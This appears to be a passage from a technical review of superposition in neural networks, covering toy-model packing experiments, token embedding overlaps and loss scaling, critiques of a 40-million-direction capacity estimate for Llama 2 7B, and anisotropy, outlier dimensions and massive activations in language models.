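Large overlaps between related features therefore don't necessarily mean that a network has run out of room. Packing limits based on ε treat every overlap as harmful, so they may underestimate how many correlated features a network can use.

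Researchers can also misread the geometry and count the wrong things. The same paper describes a network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 US cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the data contained no correlations, but the city vectors still formed a map. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions for the two map coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. Someone who assigned each city its own feature would count 1,000 features where the network mostly uses two.

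### The choice of training loss

Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks to test how the loss function affects the arrangement of feature directions. Each network passes N sparse features through d ReLU neurons and reads them out with a separate output matrix. Some networks trained on squared error and others on the fourth power of the error. Networks with random, untrained directions served as a baseline.

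One measure is cross-talk, the average squared interference under the best linear readout, divided by the lowest value possible for that N and d. The other is a worst-case limit on active features. A limit of 4.49 means that for every feature, one dot product and a threshold are enough to determine whether it is active in any combination of up to 4 active features. With 5 active, this method fails for at least one feature in some combination. The table shows the results for N = 2d.

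| Width d | Cross-talk, squared error | Cross-talk, fourth power | Limit, squared error | Limit, fourth power | Limit, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

Squared error left some features with very short vectors. Reading such a feature requires strong amplification, which also amplifies interference from all the others. Fourth-power error penalizes this neglect more heavily, because an error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 10,000 errors of 0.1, compared with 100 such errors under squared error. It therefore favors small errors on all the features over large errors on a few. The poor results for squared error are consistent with those of Elhage and colleagues, whose networks also used it and also dropped features,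 since a few neglected features are enough to produce poor results on both of these measures.

The untrained networks also came close to the minimum cross-talk, as random directions generally do, with values of 1.0025 to 1.0187. Training does raise the limit on active features, by changing the feature directions. When Borobia and colleagues trained only the output matrix and kept the directions random, the limit did not rise. But the advantage over random directions shrinks as networks get wider, from 42% at a width of 50 to 18% at 400. This may be partly because all widths had the same number of training steps, so the widest networks got the least training per parameter.

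The limit grows much more slowly than the width d, roughly as d^0.41 for the trained networks and d^0.50 for the untrained ones. This broadly agrees with the theorem of Garg and colleagues that worst-case reading needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features. The limit also depends on the total number of features, N. At a width of 200, doubling N to 4d lowered the limit from 8.04 to 5.62.

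Training a network on inputs altered to increase its error can reduce the number of features it keeps. Elhage and colleagues found that small, targeted changes to the input harmed networks with heavy superposition over three times as much as networks without it. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, half on normal inputs and half on altered ones. In one data set, 30 features had large values and 70 had small ones. Networks trained with the altered inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested, even where ordinary training kept all 100. This is not very surprising, since the alterations were about five times as large as the largest value a weak feature could take. Still, it shows that networks with the same width and the same available features can keep very different numbers of them.

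### What toy models cannot show about language models

These experiments can't measure how many features a language model has, because the researchers choose N in advance. They also choose how often each feature is active and how much it matters, and both strongly affect how many features the network keeps. For a language model, these quantities are unknown.

Most toy networks are also trained to reconstruct each feature separately, while a language model is trained only to predict text. A language model may therefore represent a feature with low accuracy, or only in contexts where it helps prediction. Its later layers also compute new features from the ones they read. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of many features in superposition, but this is much simpler than what a language model does.

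Scale also makes it unsafe to extrapolate these results to a language model. The largest networks here had about 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, or 10 features per dimension, while a million features in a stream 4,096 wide would be 244 per dimension. The small polygons cannot reach that density, and the advantage of trained over random directions was already shrinking at a width of 400.

The toy models prove that ordinary gradient descent can produce superposition. They also suggest patterns to look for in larger models, such as frequent features having more room and related features overlapping heavily. Shi and colleagues note that a toy-model prediction of how loss falls with width also fits language models, though superposition has not yet been established as the reason.

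## Overlaps among token embeddings and output vectors

A language model's token vectors are known, unlike its features. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of width d in the residual stream. The vocabulary size is known (32,000 tokens for Llama 2 7B), and anyone with the weights can compute every overlap between these vectors.

Most large models have two sets of token vectors. A token's input embedding starts the residual stream, and its output vector is a linear readout at the end of the network. The model takes the dot product of the final stream vector with each output vector, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Models with tied embeddings use the same vectors for input and output.

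Input embeddings are especially easy to study because, as Luisto points out, they don't depend on the surrounding text. Vectors from later layers depend on that text, so measurements of them vary with the sample.

However, tokens are an imperfect stand-in for features. "Cat" and "dog" share many properties, and Luisto suggests that most token vectors are combinations of more basic directions. Some of the overlap between token vectors therefore reflects meaning. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared the distances between the same 20,000 tokens in models of different sizes from the same family. In most families these distances were highly correlated despite the models' different widths, which would not happen if the vectors were placed at random.

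Overlaps between input embeddings also do less harm than overlaps between features that are active together. Only one token embedding enters the stream at each position, so errors from other token embeddings don't add up.

### A component shared by all tokens

In many models, token vectors overlap much more than random directions do. Luisto measured the overlaps between all pairs of input embeddings in 13 models. In the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, the mean overlap was 0.27 and the standard deviation was 0.054. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the mean is zero and the standard deviation is 0.036. The mean overlap was 0.44 in one version of BERT and 0.06 in the smallest T5.

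If the mean overlap is positive, the vectors share a component. For a large set of unit vectors, the mean overlap nearly equals the squared length of their average. The average vector in GPT-2 therefore has a length of about 0.52, whereas the average of random directions would have a length close to zero.

This shared component need not cause interference. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and adding the same vector to every output vector changes every score by the same amount. Suppose a model's output vectors have length 1 and zero overlap, and we add the same vector to each, with length 0.6 and orthogonal to all of them. Every overlap rises to 0.36/1.36, or about 0.26, but the model's predictions stay the same.

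The training algorithm may be part of the cause. With plain gradient descent, the updates to the output vectors add up to zero at every step, so their average doesn't move. Adam, a widely used optimizer, scales each token's update by a running estimate of the size of that token's own gradients, so the updates no longer cancel and the average drifts. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) identifies this as the root cause of the uneven spread of token vectors and proposes using one scale for the whole vocabulary.

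Recent models tend to have a much smaller shared component. In eight of them, *LLaCO* (2026) reports mean overlaps of 0.016 to 0.030 between input embeddings. But the average overlap between a token and its nearest neighbor was 0.23 to 0.49. For 32,000 random directions at a width of 4,096, that average would be about 0.07. Most pairs of tokens are therefore nearly orthogonal, but a typical token has at least one close neighbor, such as the same word with a capital letter.

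### Overlap and loss as models get wider

If overlaps between token vectors cause prediction errors, wider models should make fewer errors because they have more room for the vectors. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used this idea in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* to explain why a model's loss, its average prediction error, falls as a power of its size.

They started from the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,240 features and widths of 8 to 1,024. On average, one feature was active per input, and some features were more frequent than others. They controlled superposition by adjusting weight decay. Positive decay produced weak superposition, in which the network kept roughly as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. Negative decay pushed every feature's vector towards length 1 and produced strong superposition, in which the network represented all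 the features along overlapping directions.

Under weak superposition, the loss comes from dropped features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and a network of width d keeps the d most common, the total frequency of the rest is proportional to 1/d^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. The loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did.

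Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference, which grows with the square of the overlaps. The mean squared overlap of evenly spread directions is about 1/d, so doubling the width d should halve the loss. Liu and colleagues fitted a loss proportional to 1/d^β for three frequency distributions and found β = 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05. When frequencies fell off very steeply, β was larger, at about 2(α − 1).

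The most frequent features had vectors longer than 1 and small overlaps with one another. There were roughly d²/2 of them, close to the upper bound of d(d + 1)/2 for equiangular lines, and in most cases their overlaps varied less than those of random directions. The rarer features overlapped more. The toy networks had therefore learned to arrange features better than chance, at least the common ones.

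Liu and colleagues then treated tokens as features and measured the output vectors of four families of language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. All the output vectors had lengths well above zero, and there were far more tokens than dimensions, which they took as evidence of strong superposition. The mean squared overlap roughly followed 1/d, but the data were so noisy that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them.

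Luisto's measurements of GPT-2 do not follow this pattern. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so its input embeddings are also its output vectors. The mean squared overlap, calculated as the square of the mean plus the variance, is 0.076 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.098 for the next size up, or 58 and 100 times 1/d. The overlap rises with width because the shared component dominates it.

A perfect 1/d trend would still show only that the vectors spread fairly evenly over the available dimensions. It would not show that training had packed the tokens efficiently, because random directions follow the same trend.

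#### The link to loss

Liu and colleagues connected overlaps to loss by considering a simplified case in which the final stream vector points exactly along the correct token's output vector. Every other token then gets a score proportional to the overlap between its output vector and the correct token's. When the overlaps are small, the part of the loss that depends on the width d is approximately proportional to their squares, which scale as 1/d.

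They tested the prediction on four collections of text by fitting

L = A/d^β + L₀

to the losses of all the models. The constants A and β were the same for every model, but L₀ could differ for each combination of model family and text collection, so the fit had 18 parameters in all. It gave β = 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, another family of models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

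An exponent near 1 is consistent with interference between token vectors but doesn't establish it as the cause. Wider models usually have more layers and many more parameters, and the fit has no separate term for depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how loss depends on depth. They argued that if model builders balance width against depth, the parts of the loss that depend on each should shrink at a similar rate, and a single fit would then give an exponent near 1 for their sum.

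*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) added a term proportional to 1/depth and another for training time. The formula fits the Pythia models, but Liu and Gore called the evidence on width and depth less conclusive than the evidence on training time, because the models span a limited range of sizes. They fitted the width and depth terms to only six models. The Chinchilla data cover more combinations and support the formula better. At the best shape for a given number of parameters, width accounts for two-thirds of the loss that width and depth cause together.

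Other theories also predict that loss falls as a power of model size. In many of them, this happens because models learn common patterns first and the frequencies of patterns follow a power law. Liu and colleagues also cite a theory that predicts the same 1/d because many parts of a network do the same task with independent errors, and a wider network averages over more of these errors. They think this theory applies mainly to models that are large for their task.

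Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output vectors but do not show what drives the loss across the whole network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how loss changes with width or feature statistics. A more direct experiment would change the overlaps while keeping width and depth fixed. Liu and colleagues did this in the toy network but not in language models. In the toy network, stronger superposition gave lower loss.

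### Two classes of embeddings

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, used token overlaps to estimate how many directions a model's stream can hold. The packing theorems need a value for ε, and Guha proposed reading it from the input embeddings:

ε = mean overlap + 2 × standard deviation

The idea is that most pairs of tokens are unrelated, so the bulk of the distribution shows how much accidental overlap the model tolerates. Pairs above the threshold are assumed to be related, such as "cat" and "cats", so their overlap should not count against orthogonality.

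Guha calculated ε for 45 models and found two classes. The value was above 0.2 in 14 models, most of them relatively narrow, and below 0.1 in the other 31. Guha concluded that models in the first class do not use superposition at the level of embeddings and applied the capacity estimate only to those in the second.

A high ε does not show that the token vectors are hard to tell apart, because it may only mean that they share a large component, which raises the mean overlap. All of these models still have far more tokens than dimensions.

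Tied embeddings account for much of the split between models with a high ε and those with a low one. Nearly all the models with a high ε have tied embeddings, although a few tied models, including some of Google's Gemma models, have a low ε. Guha found that in untied models, a token's input and output vectors are nearly orthogonal, so each token has two separate directions.

In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found that tied vectors mainly serve the output. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model. Coordinates in separately trained models don't correspond, so they first fitted a linear map from one set of vectors to the other. The tied vectors then had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied output vectors and 0.53 with the untied input embeddings. For GPT-Neo and Pythia, a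 similar pair of models, the averages were 0.64 and 0.51.

Tied vectors are biased towards the output because the output layer produces much larger gradients than the input layer early in training. When Lopardo and colleagues scaled up the input gradients, this bias shrank. In the untied OLMo model, the output vectors also changed much faster than the input embeddings. After 20,000 training steps, the output vectors' average cosine similarity to their starting values was 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the input embeddings.

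Training starts from random vectors, so this suggests a simple explanation for Guha's two classes. Untied input embeddings are nearly orthogonal largely because they started that way and moved little. Tied embeddings move much further and can pick up a large shared component. If so, a low ε would reveal little about how much overlap between features the model can tolerate.

### Packing vectors by numerical optimization

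To convert ε into a number of directions, Guha first measured random sets. For each width d and number of vectors N, he generated 1,000 sets and recorded the smallest value that the largest overlap took in any of them. The results closely fit

N = exp(dε²/3.03)

For Llama 2 7B, with d = 4,096 and ε = 0.0645, this gives only 277 directions, although the model has 32,000 tokens. Guha concluded that training packs vectors much more tightly than chance would.

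Guha therefore looked for better arrangements by numerical optimization. His algorithm started from random unit vectors and repeatedly adjusted them to reduce the sum of all the overlaps, each raised to a power between 40 and 60. With such a high power, the largest overlaps make up nearly all of the sum, so the algorithm mainly separates the pairs that overlap most. He ran it with 2,000 to 32,000 vectors at widths from 32 to 4,096.

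A formula of the same type as before, based on the logarithm of N, fitted these results badly, with an average error of 975%. Replacing N with N/d inside the logarithm cut the error to 7.9%:

ε = √(C ln(N/d)/d), or N = d exp(dε²/C), with C = 1.293

The change makes sense because d directions can be exactly orthogonal, and the new formula correctly gives ε = 0 when N = d. A version with four fitted constants lowered the error to 5.4%:

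ε = √(0.458 × (ln(N^1.067/d))^1.447 / d^0.972)

Guha used the four-constant formula to estimate how many directions individual models can hold. For Llama 2 7B, it gives 40 million directions, which would leave plenty of room for the vocabulary and millions of features. Guha calls this number the model's "representational capacity" and describes it as an upper bound.

### Problems with the 40 million estimate

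The formulas describe the largest overlap in a set, but Guha's ε is not a largest overlap. If overlaps are normally distributed, about 2.3% of pairs exceed the mean plus two standard deviations. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is about 12 million pairs, or over 700 for each token, and few tokens are closely related to that many others.

The same mistake explains why the random formula appears to fail. Guha's fit gives a largest overlap of about 0.088 for 32,000 random directions at d = 4,096. A lower threshold of 0.0645, which millions of Llama's token pairs exceed, therefore corresponds to far fewer directions.

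For any large set of random directions at d = 4,096, Guha's method gives an ε of 2/64, or about 0.031. The random formula allows only about 4 directions at that ε, so the method would wrongly suggest that a set of 32,000 random directions is packed thousands of times more tightly than random directions can be.

The token vectors in Llama 2 7B overlap more than random directions would. Roughly 12 million pairs overlap by more than 0.0645, compared with about 19,000 expected in a random set of the same size. The same is true of all 31 models with a low ε, where ε is between 1.4 and 4.5 times what random directions would give. The table shows six of these models.

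| Model | Width d | ε in the model | ε for random directions, 2/√d | Guha's capacity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 0.063 | 0.044 | 480,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 40 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 6.4 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 8 × 10^15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 44 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 122 billion |

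Guha noticed that wider models tend to have a lower ε and suggested that they may favor reliable features over more features. But ε falls even faster with width for random directions. In the three Llama 3.1 models, from narrowest to widest, ε is 1.8, 2.0 and 3.1 times the random value.

The estimates also depend heavily on the formula. For Llama 2 7B, the formula with one constant gives 2.2 billion directions, over 50 times the 40 million from the formula with four. Both fit the optimized sets well, but those sets contained at most 32,000 vectors, or 7.8 per dimension at this width. Estimating 40 million means extrapolating to almost 10,000 per dimension. Small errors in ε also matter, since raising it by 5% multiplies the simpler formula's result by almost four.

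Both formulas describe only what one optimization method achieved, so neither is an upper bound. At d = 4,096, the Reed–Solomon construction gives 1.07 billion directions with overlaps of at most 0.0625. That is 27 times Guha's estimate for Llama 2 7B, which allows slightly larger overlaps. The difference is larger for smaller overlaps. At ε = 1/64, both of Guha's formulas give between 8,000 and 10,000 directions, while Kerdock codes give 8.4 million.

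Luisto also searched numerically for nearly orthogonal sets of vectors, using random vectors, random projections and an optimization similar to Guha's. At a width of 768 and a maximum overlap of 0.1, he estimated that roughly 1,000 to 100,000 vectors were achievable. Guha's simpler formula gives about 290,000. Such searches can miss larger sets that are harder to find, so the true maximum may be much higher.

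Guha acknowledges that the choice of two standard deviations is a rule of thumb and that capacity depends exponentially on ε². At a width of 8,192, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million to 2 × 10^14. He therefore considers the absolute numbers unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models.

Even comparisons of these estimates between models are doubtful. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same width, but the estimate for Llama 2 70B is almost 200 million times higher because its token vectors overlap more. That greater overlap doesn't show that the stream has room for more features, since it could just as well mean that the embeddings encode more shared meaning.

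Guha also stresses that the method assumes, without proof, that features tolerate the same overlap as token embeddings. Features are active to varying degrees, and operations such as normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer, may impose different limits. The number of directions that fit also doesn't show how many features a model has learned or how many its layers can process. He suggests measuring near-orthogonality in the stream at intermediate layers, across many inputs, as the most direct test of whether an ε taken from embeddings applies there.

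## Anisotropy, outlier dimensions and effective dimensionality

Every packing and interference formula so far uses the full width d, which is only right if features can spread over all d dimensions. Activations in trained models look far from evenly spread. They tend to point in similar directions, which researchers call anisotropy. In the middle layers of some models, a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance. If only 10 of a stream's 4,096 dimensions were usable, the stream could not hold millions of nearly orthogonal directions.

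### Measures that disagree

The simplest measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen tokens. It is 0 if the vectors spread evenly in all directions and close to 1 if they all lie in a narrow cone.

Effective dimensionality describes how the vectors spread around their mean. Principal component analysis splits this spread into d orthogonal directions, called components, ordered by variance. If λ_i is the variance along component i, three common measures are:

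- the number of components that together account for a given share of the variance, such as 90%
- the participation ratio, (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²
- the effective rank, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is the standard deviation √λ_i divided by the sum of all the standard deviations

The participation ratio and the effective rank both equal d if every component has the same variance, and 1 if a single component has all the variance. Some researchers calculate the entropy in the effective rank from variances instead of standard deviations, which gives the largest components much more weight.

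Suppose that in a stream 4,096 wide, one component has a variance of 40,950 and each of the others has a variance of 1.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Components for 90% of the variance | 1 |
| Components for 99% of the variance | 3,646 |
| Participation ratio | 1.2 |
| Effective rank, from variances | 2.9 |
| Effective rank, from standard deviations | 3,347 |

The large component has 91% of the variance, so it passes the 90% mark by itself. The participation ratio squares the variances, so the large component dominates even more. With standard deviations, the large component is only about 202 times the size of each small one, rather than 40,950 times, and the thousands of small components together outweigh it.

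Average cosine similarity can conflict with all of these. If the large component has the same value on every token, the average cosine is about 0.91, but subtracting the mean removes that component and leaves 4,095 equal ones. If the component is instead positive on half the tokens and negative on the other half, the average cosine is zero, but the participation ratio is 1.2.

### From narrow cones to massive activations

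Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in the early language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. The average was above zero in almost every layer. In the last layer of GPT-2, the vectors were almost parallel on average.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that a few "rogue" coordinates dominate these cosines. These coordinates responded strongly to periods and to the first position in a text. In most layers of GPT-2, the average cosine was above 0.99 between two tokens in first position and 0.62 between tokens elsewhere, so the first position explains only part of the anisotropy.

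Large coordinates also make it harder to store activations as 8-bit numbers. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) studied models with up to 13 billion parameters and found that in large models, an outlier dimension appears in most layers or in none. The paper counts a dimension as an outlier if its values exceed 6 on at least 6% of tokens and in at least a quarter of the layers.

Massive activations are much larger and much rarer than outlier dimensions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them as single values above 100 that are at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. They occur at two fixed coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first period or line break. Neither coordinate is among the model's ten outlier dimensions, as Dettmers and colleagues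 define them.

Massive activations are essential to the model, but they carry almost no information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same four to their average values instead did not change accuracy.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how these values arise. One or two early feed-forward layers contain a trigger direction s and add roughly λ(s · x)² to certain coordinates, with a very large λ. These coordinates share nearly the same trigger, so they become large together. Later layers add little to them, so the values stay in the stream until a layer near the end cancels them by adding their negative. The first token reliably sets off the trigger because it can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply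 the same linear map to it in every text. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position.

Training singles out particular coordinates of the residual stream, although the architecture treats them all alike. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) found that coordinate 2533 also stands out in the attention weights of all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B.

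One very long vector is enough to produce a low effective dimensionality. Without centering, the variance along the top component is at least the variance along that vector's direction, which includes the vector's full squared length. In Llama 2 7B, the two massive values give a token's vector a length of about 2,970, compared with about 19 for an ordinary token. If two tokens in a text of 4,096 have massive activations, they account for roughly 90% of the text's variance, so the effective dimensionality would be low even if the other 4,094 vectors were spread evenly over every dimension. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves a general version of this. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the drop in entropy appeared together with the extreme length of the first token's vector.

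### Measurements in recent models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted how many components account for 90% of the variance in the stream vectors of words in English sentences, for each of 16 models. The table shows these counts. The last column shows how often a linear probe on the middle layer identified a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked".

| Model | Width d | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Base form identified |
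|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 | 73.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 | 61.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 | 79.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 | 75.5% |

The difference between Llama and the first three models probably comes largely from which tokens were in the sample. Li and Subramani recorded values up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 40 in Llama. However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found massive activations in Llama 3 8B, on the first token. Llama's tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of every text, so the first token is never a word. The tokenizers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 add no such marker by default, so their first token comes from the first word. The sentences averaged 6.5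 words, so first words made up a large share of the sample for these models.

The probe results are also evidence against equating variance with capacity. Pythia had the best score in the table, although one component held 90% of its variance. A linear probe probably could not tell apart the 7,848 base forms in the data if most of the information lay in one dimension. The probes did nearly as well when each word had a random label, which suggests that they memorized words instead of finding a general pattern. Even then, a linear probe can memorize a label for each word only if the words' vectors are distinguishable.

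For grammatical features, such as whether a noun is plural, accuracy in the middle layer was between 96% and 97% in all six models. Li and Subramani also added vectors to the stream to change these features. According to their abstract, this worked less well in layers with low effective dimensionality, but their detailed results do not show this pattern. The change succeeded at least 98% of the time in most models, and the one clear exception, DeBERTa-v3-Large, had no collapse. They measured success with their own probe, not by checking the text the model then generated.

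Excluding the longest vectors changes the results substantially. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million vectors for each type of activation, subtracted the mean, and dropped vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the average. The residual stream then had an effective rank of about 90% of its width in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. Feed-forward outputs were similar, but attention outputs reached only about 60%.

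The lower value for attention comes mainly from the matrix that maps the heads' results back to width d. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 heads in a layer writes to a 128-dimensional subspace. These subspaces could span all 4,096 dimensions only if they were independent, but in practice they overlap. A single attention layer therefore has fewer dimensions for its features than the whole stream.

### Putting a smaller d into the formulas

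The next table replaces d with several of these measurements. The number of directions is calculated for a maximum overlap of 0.2. The limit on active features is d/(8 ln N), with N = 1 million features in total, and the last column gives √(k/d) for k = 37 active features.

| Value used for d | Source of the value | Directions that fit | Limit on active features | Typical interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
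| 4,096 | Full width | at least 1.9 × 10^35 | 37 | 0.10 |
| 3,686 | Effective rank of 90% | at least 5 × 10^31 | 33 | 0.10 |
| 2,051 | 90% of variance, Llama-3.1-8B | at least 3 × 10^17 | 18 | 0.13 |
| 25 | Participation ratio of a small model | at most 337 | below 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 90% of variance, Pythia-6.9B | 1 | below 1 | 6.1 |

Halving d reduces the number of directions by about 18 orders of magnitude, but still leaves far more than a model's weights could specify. The limit on active features falls in proportion to d, so a moderate reduction in d matters more for that limit. If d were 25 or 1, superposition of millions of features would be impossible.

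### Why variance is a poor guide to capacity

The very low values are misleading because a readout can ignore a large component. Suppose the stream is

x = a₁v₁ + … + a_N v_N + s u

where u is a unit vector and s is a huge number unrelated to the features. A readout orthogonal to u is unaffected by s. If every readout has to be orthogonal to u, the features still have d − 1 dimensions available, however large s is. The participation ratio, by contrast, falls towards 1 as s varies more.

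The readouts must be very nearly orthogonal to u. If s were 2,970, as on the first token in Llama 2 7B, a readout with the typical random overlap of 0.016 with u would be off by about 46.

The same reasoning applies to uneven variance in general. If we multiply the stream by any invertible matrix M and adjust each readout b to match, every reading stays the same:

(M⁻ᵀb) · (Ma) = b · a

If M shrank half of the dimensions to a thousandth of their size, cosines and the participation ratio would change drastically, but the interference between features would not. Capacity falls only if the shrunken features become so small that noise or rounding errors hide them. Without noise, capacity depends on how many dimensions the activations vary in at all.

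The participation ratio is the right replacement for d in one case, when the feature directions themselves are unevenly spread and each feature's readout lies along its own direction. The average squared overlap is then 1 divided by the participation ratio of those directions, calculated without subtracting their mean. For evenly spread directions, this is 1/d. However, the published values describe activations, where strong and frequent features count for much more than weak and rare ones, so a few strong features can lower the participation ratio even if all the feature directions are evenly spread.

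#### Cosines depend on the mean and the inner product

The activation vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the mean over all tokens is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. If we instead divide the first coordinate by 10, the vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Adjusting the next layer's weights and biases could undo either change, so none of the three cosines is the true value.

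Rescaling coordinates before taking dot products changes the inner product. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch propose an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal, and estimate it from the covariance of the model's output vectors. An average cosine near 1 under the ordinary inner product is therefore weak evidence about whether later layers can tell the vectors apart.

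#### The effect of normalization

Most current models normalize the stream before each layer by rescaling every token's vector to length √d. This preserves the vector's direction but makes the size of each feature depend on everything else in the vector. On a token with massive activations in Llama 2 7B, the ordinary coordinates are about 150 times smaller after normalization than on other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that normalization makes the vectors of such tokens nearly identical, so these tokens have much less room for readable features. Normalization treats each token separately, so the other tokens keep their full range.

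### Models with fewer outliers

If massive activations used up much of a model's capacity, removing them should improve its predictions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested design changes by training 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. The table shows some of the results. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Design | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
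| Standard | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| Second normalization after each layer | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 |
| Bounded function in place of normalization | 153 | 10.0 |
| Attention heads with learned gates | 186 | 10.1 |

The largest activation varies by a factor of about 400, while perplexity barely changes. This suggests that massive activations take up little capacity, although the experiment did not count features directly.

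Sun, Chen and colleagues found that models with extra learned keys and values in their attention layers also do not develop massive activations. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) describes a way to suppress massive activations by rescaling attention values, and argues that these activations normally help regulate gradients during training.

Researchers disagree about whether models need these outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard massive activations as a by-product of the usual placement of normalization. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, split the stream into a working part and a protected part that only the output reads. The outlier reappeared in the protected part in models with 160 million and 290 million parameters, which suggests that outliers don't arise only because one stream has to serve both purposes. In the larger model, the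 most prominent coordinate was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard model, but normalizing the queries and keys lowered the ratio just as much, to 6.8. The dispute matters little for capacity, since the outliers take up only a few directions in either case.

The participation ratio can also change substantially without affecting measured performance. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained versions of GPT-2 with a width of 768. The ratio was about 10 in the middle of the network and at least 70 in the last layer. Training every layer to be readable by the output vectors cut the ratio in the earlier layers from about 25 to 14, while inserting a fixed rotation partway through the network roughly doubled it. In both cases, the model performed as well as the ordinary one. Either the participation ratio is a poor measure of what the model can represent, or the tests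 were too coarse to detect the difference.

*Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that middle layers can work with fewer dimensions. The middle layers of its models read and write only some of the stream's coordinates, down to 30% of the standard width at the narrowest point. At 2 billion parameters, this design reached a loss of 2.726, and a constant-width model reached 2.751. Entropy fell to almost zero in the constant-width model's middle layers, but not in the new design's. However, later layers can still read the coordinates that a narrow layer skips, so the stream may need its full width for storage even though a middle layer doesn't need to read all of it.

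### Directions that affect predictions

Perturbation tests measure directly which directions matter to the output. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, approximated how a small change δ at one layer alters the model's next-token probabilities:

change in the prediction ≈ ½ δᵀKδ

Here KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, measures the change. The matrix K depends on the text, the layer and the position of the prediction. The prediction is most sensitive to changes along the eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues.

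Mudarisov and colleagues then moved activations the same distance along sensitive directions and along the remaining ones. At almost every layer, moving them along the sensitive directions changed the prediction by orders of magnitude more. The participation ratio of K's eigenvalues grew towards the later layers but stayed far below the width. Each prediction therefore depends strongly on relatively few directions.

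The rest of the stream can still matter, because every prediction has its own K and a direction that is irrelevant to one prediction may determine another. The stream also carries information that the model needs only for later tokens.

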